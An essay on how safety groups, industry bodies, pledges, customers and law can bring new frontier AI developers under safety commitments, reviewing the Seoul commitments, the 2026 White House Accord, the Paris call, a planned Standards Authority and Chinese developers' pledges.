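Private contact can start earliest. A safety group that learns of a new team can ask whoever decides on releases how large the next training run will be, which dangerous abilities the team will test for, who can stop a release, and whom other labs should call in an emergency. In return, the group can offer free advice on tests and security. The newcomer gives up some staff time and takes a small risk that its plans will leak. A conversation may be the only way to learn a team's attitude to safety, which over half of the projects in the 2020 survey had not made clear in public.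 The team can also make changes most easily at this stage, before the company has promised investors a release date. However, the newcomer can stop answering at any time.

An industry body can offer more, such as collections of jailbreaks and warnings about attackers. But the Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions keep out most young companies. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes a planned voluntary trial with other frontier companies. This would suit xAI better than a start-up that has not yet trained a large model. A newcomer would also have to trust its largest competitors with information about its weaknesses.

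A public pledge is easy to sign and improves a company's standing with customers and regulators. If the company breaks the pledge, critics can quote it. In the US, a broken promise can also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. But a company can sign without changing anything it does, so a pledge is worth little unless someone checks whether the company keeps it.

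Customers and cloud providers can set conditions that a newcomer has commercial reasons to meet. For example, a bank could refuse to buy a model without an independent test report. But one customer's demand is seldom enough. Suppose the tests cost a start-up $2 million a year, and it expects $20 million in sales and keeps 30% of that as profit. Customers responsible for over a third of its sales would have to insist on the tests before refusing cost the start-up more than testing.

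A cloud provider has more power, because a developer without chips cannot train a model. Safe Superintelligence has no customers, but it gets chips from Google, which could have set conditions for supplying them. No cloud provider could have done the same to DeepSeek, whose parent company owned its chips. The largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) also build frontier models, so a new developer would be accepting terms from its rivals. If the three agreed on common terms, they would also have to consider competition law.

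Only law can bind new developers without their consent. It also makes careful companies less likely to lose business to careless ones, because both must follow the same rules. Complying requires legal advice and record-keeping and causes delays, which burden small companies most. Rules that apply only above a compute threshold exempt most of these companies, but also some capable models. At the federal level, the US relies on consent. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a government review of certain frontier models before release, but developers can choose whether to take part, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

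### Who kept the Seoul commitments

The widest earlier attempt to sign up developers was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The group included Google and OpenAI, as well as South Korea's Naver, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

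In March 2025 METR counted 12 companies that had published such a framework, all of them signatories. The eight signatories that had not included Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax. METR's count included xAI, which had published only a draft and did not publish a final version until August.

Twelve out of 20 is more than one might expect from a promise without penalties, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the commitments can account for at most nine. Company size does not explain who kept the promise. Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, had published a framework, while the much larger Mistral had not.

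Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said it was honouring the commitments, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

Pledges can also lose force when the government behind them changes. After Trump's election in November 2024, the news site FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety promises they had made to the Biden administration. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies that stayed silent still stood by their promises.

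### The arrangements of 2026

Two of the four main arrangements of 2026 have signatories, and two are still plans.

| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's pilot (planned) | The Forum's six members and other frontier companies, not yet named | None to share | None announced | None announced |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with wider membership undecided | Expected to cover tests before release, incident reports and existing safety promises | Certified outside auditors, and perhaps the Authority's own tests | Undecided |
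| White House Accord (29 September) | Six US companies | Controls on models in training and use, with an internal team to run them | External auditor and a committee of independent directors | None |
| Paris call (9 November) | Nine or ten companies and several governments | Disclose abilities and risks, be able to shut models down, share warnings | Independent evaluation where "appropriate" | None of its own |

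#### The White House Accord

In the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and makes sure those models do not get into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. A board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

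Trump called the Accord "morally binding", though it is voluntary, and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the Accord balanced regulation with freedom to innovate.

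The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry it out (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to Reuters.

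Unlike the September text, these dates let outsiders see whether a company is late. But the companies had only 28 days after the meeting to hire an auditor, and the auditor may start a month before there are any standards to audit against. Each company also sets its own standards, so six companies could pass their audits by meeting six different sets of standards.

A new developer could use the four layers as a template, and a large customer could write them into a contract. A start-up would find the board committee hardest to set up, because founders and investors often fill every seat on a young company's board. The start-up would first have to bring in independent directors.

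#### The Paris call

The Paris call recruited more new names than the Accord did, but the official lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the call as open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra governments, but the omission of Sakana AI may be an oversight.

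Five of the ten companies on the Canadian list had not signed the Seoul commitments: Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Adding them is progress in recruiting newcomers, but few of them are likely to build the most dangerous models. Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators and Synthesia for video. Google and Meta had signed in Seoul but did not join in Paris.

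By signing the call, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them to judge when that is. Their commitment to be able to shut models down is firmer, because it covers training and internal use as well as public release. However, it applies only to operations "within their control", and a developer can't shut down copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

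The text addresses this problem only in general terms. Developers agree that abliteration, a way of altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, is a risk that needs attention. They do not promise to make their models harder to alter, or to test an altered copy before release. A newcomer could run such a test fairly cheaply.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits. In Seoul, each company had at least promised to set its own limit. The Paris signatories plan to build a common evaluation framework, which could later lead to shared limits. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so any penalty would have to come from those authorities.

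### Whether the Standards Authority exists

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a project of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, is best treated as planned until its founders announce a launch. One news aggregator has reported that it launched, but better sources describe only a plan. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 15 September that the three companies were working on it. Later that month, The Information gave only a target date, the end of 2026 or early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that even the name was tentative.

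The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create one, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

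The Authority would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was one possible scientific adviser. If she took the post, METR would be evaluating companies that also financed the Authority, her other employer, so her two roles would need careful separation.

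The model for the Authority is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises US brokers. But FINRA's power comes from US law, which requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to stop selling to the public. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes or refuses to admit.

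The planned Authority would have neither of these supports. A developer that disliked its rules could stay out and keep selling, and one it treated unfairly would have no official to turn to. Customers could partly replace the legal duty by buying only from members, but that would make fair admission even more important.

### Rules written by the leading labs

In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere's signing of the Paris call two months later is consistent with his argument, since governments had helped to write it.

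Rules can shut out rivals even when nobody intends them to. If a set of tests and an audit cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.03% of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of a start-up that spends $30 million. The leading labs also tend to write rules that suit the way they work. They run their models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and ban accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it, so a rule that every developer must monitor its users would amount to a ban on open-weight models.

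李 reports that some people in the industry fear this kind of barrier, especially for open-weight developers, who might struggle to take part in writing the standards. At first, the Authority would probably not evaluate Meta's models or those of many open-weight developers. If their models became capable enough, these developers might later have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

Open-weight models match the best closed ones within months. If their developers were left out, the Authority's members could agree to withhold a dangerous ability, but they would bear the whole commercial cost and delay its spread only briefly. Some members would probably conclude that the rules were not worth keeping.

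The first objection is stronger for less capable models, but the second is stronger for the most capable ones, because the harm from a dangerous model does not depend on the size of the company that built it. A sensible rule would therefore base a developer's duties on what its model can do. A start-up with a weak model would only have to run a short test showing that the model is weak. A developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid would face full tests before release, whether it planned to sell access or publish the weights.

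The leading labs could also pay for newcomers' tests. Hassabis expected industry to mostly fund the body he proposed in July. If 20 newcomers a year each needed $3 million worth of tests, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could cover the cost for $20 million each a year. Open-weight developers should also be able to vote on the standards, not just comment on them, because others may not notice when a rule is impossible for open-weight developers to follow.

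These measures would make joining easier, but they would not give an excluded company an independent appeal or bind a developer that refused to join. Government oversight could do both, so dropping it has made the planned Authority weaker against reckless developers and less fair to careful ones.

### Chinese developers

No Chinese company is among the named participants in any of the four arrangements, and China has not signed the Paris call. But several Chinese developers have made safety commitments. Zhipu was one of the original Seoul signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, though none of the three was on METR's list of companies with published frameworks in March 2025.

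In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. Western companies have made similar promises. The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that the Chinese companies did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

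Chinese law goes further than these pledges by making new developers known to the government when they launch a public service. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But the assessment mostly covers prohibited content, and a company that only publishes weights or uses a model internally may not need one.

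It is unrealistic for now to expect Chinese developers to join an American industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members could hardly send a list of Claude's weaknesses to a company that Anthropic accuses of distilling it. A Chinese developer could more easily endorse the Paris call, which wouldn't require joining a group that includes its accusers. The call's signatories also plan a public collection of safety tests and results, which any developer could use without signing anything.

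After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 that the US and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The governments could use the channel to tell each other about an accident even if the companies involved do not speak to each other. The channel does not require any developer to test a model or report a fault.

A warning from a Chinese developer would also have to go from the developer to Beijing, from Beijing to Washington, and from Washington to American labs. If each of these three steps succeeded 70% of the time, only about 34% of warnings would arrive (0.7³). If each step took three days, a warning would take nine days to arrive. Researchers who already know each other could warn each other directly, so safety groups have good reason to stay in touch with Chinese labs even when those labs can't become formal members.
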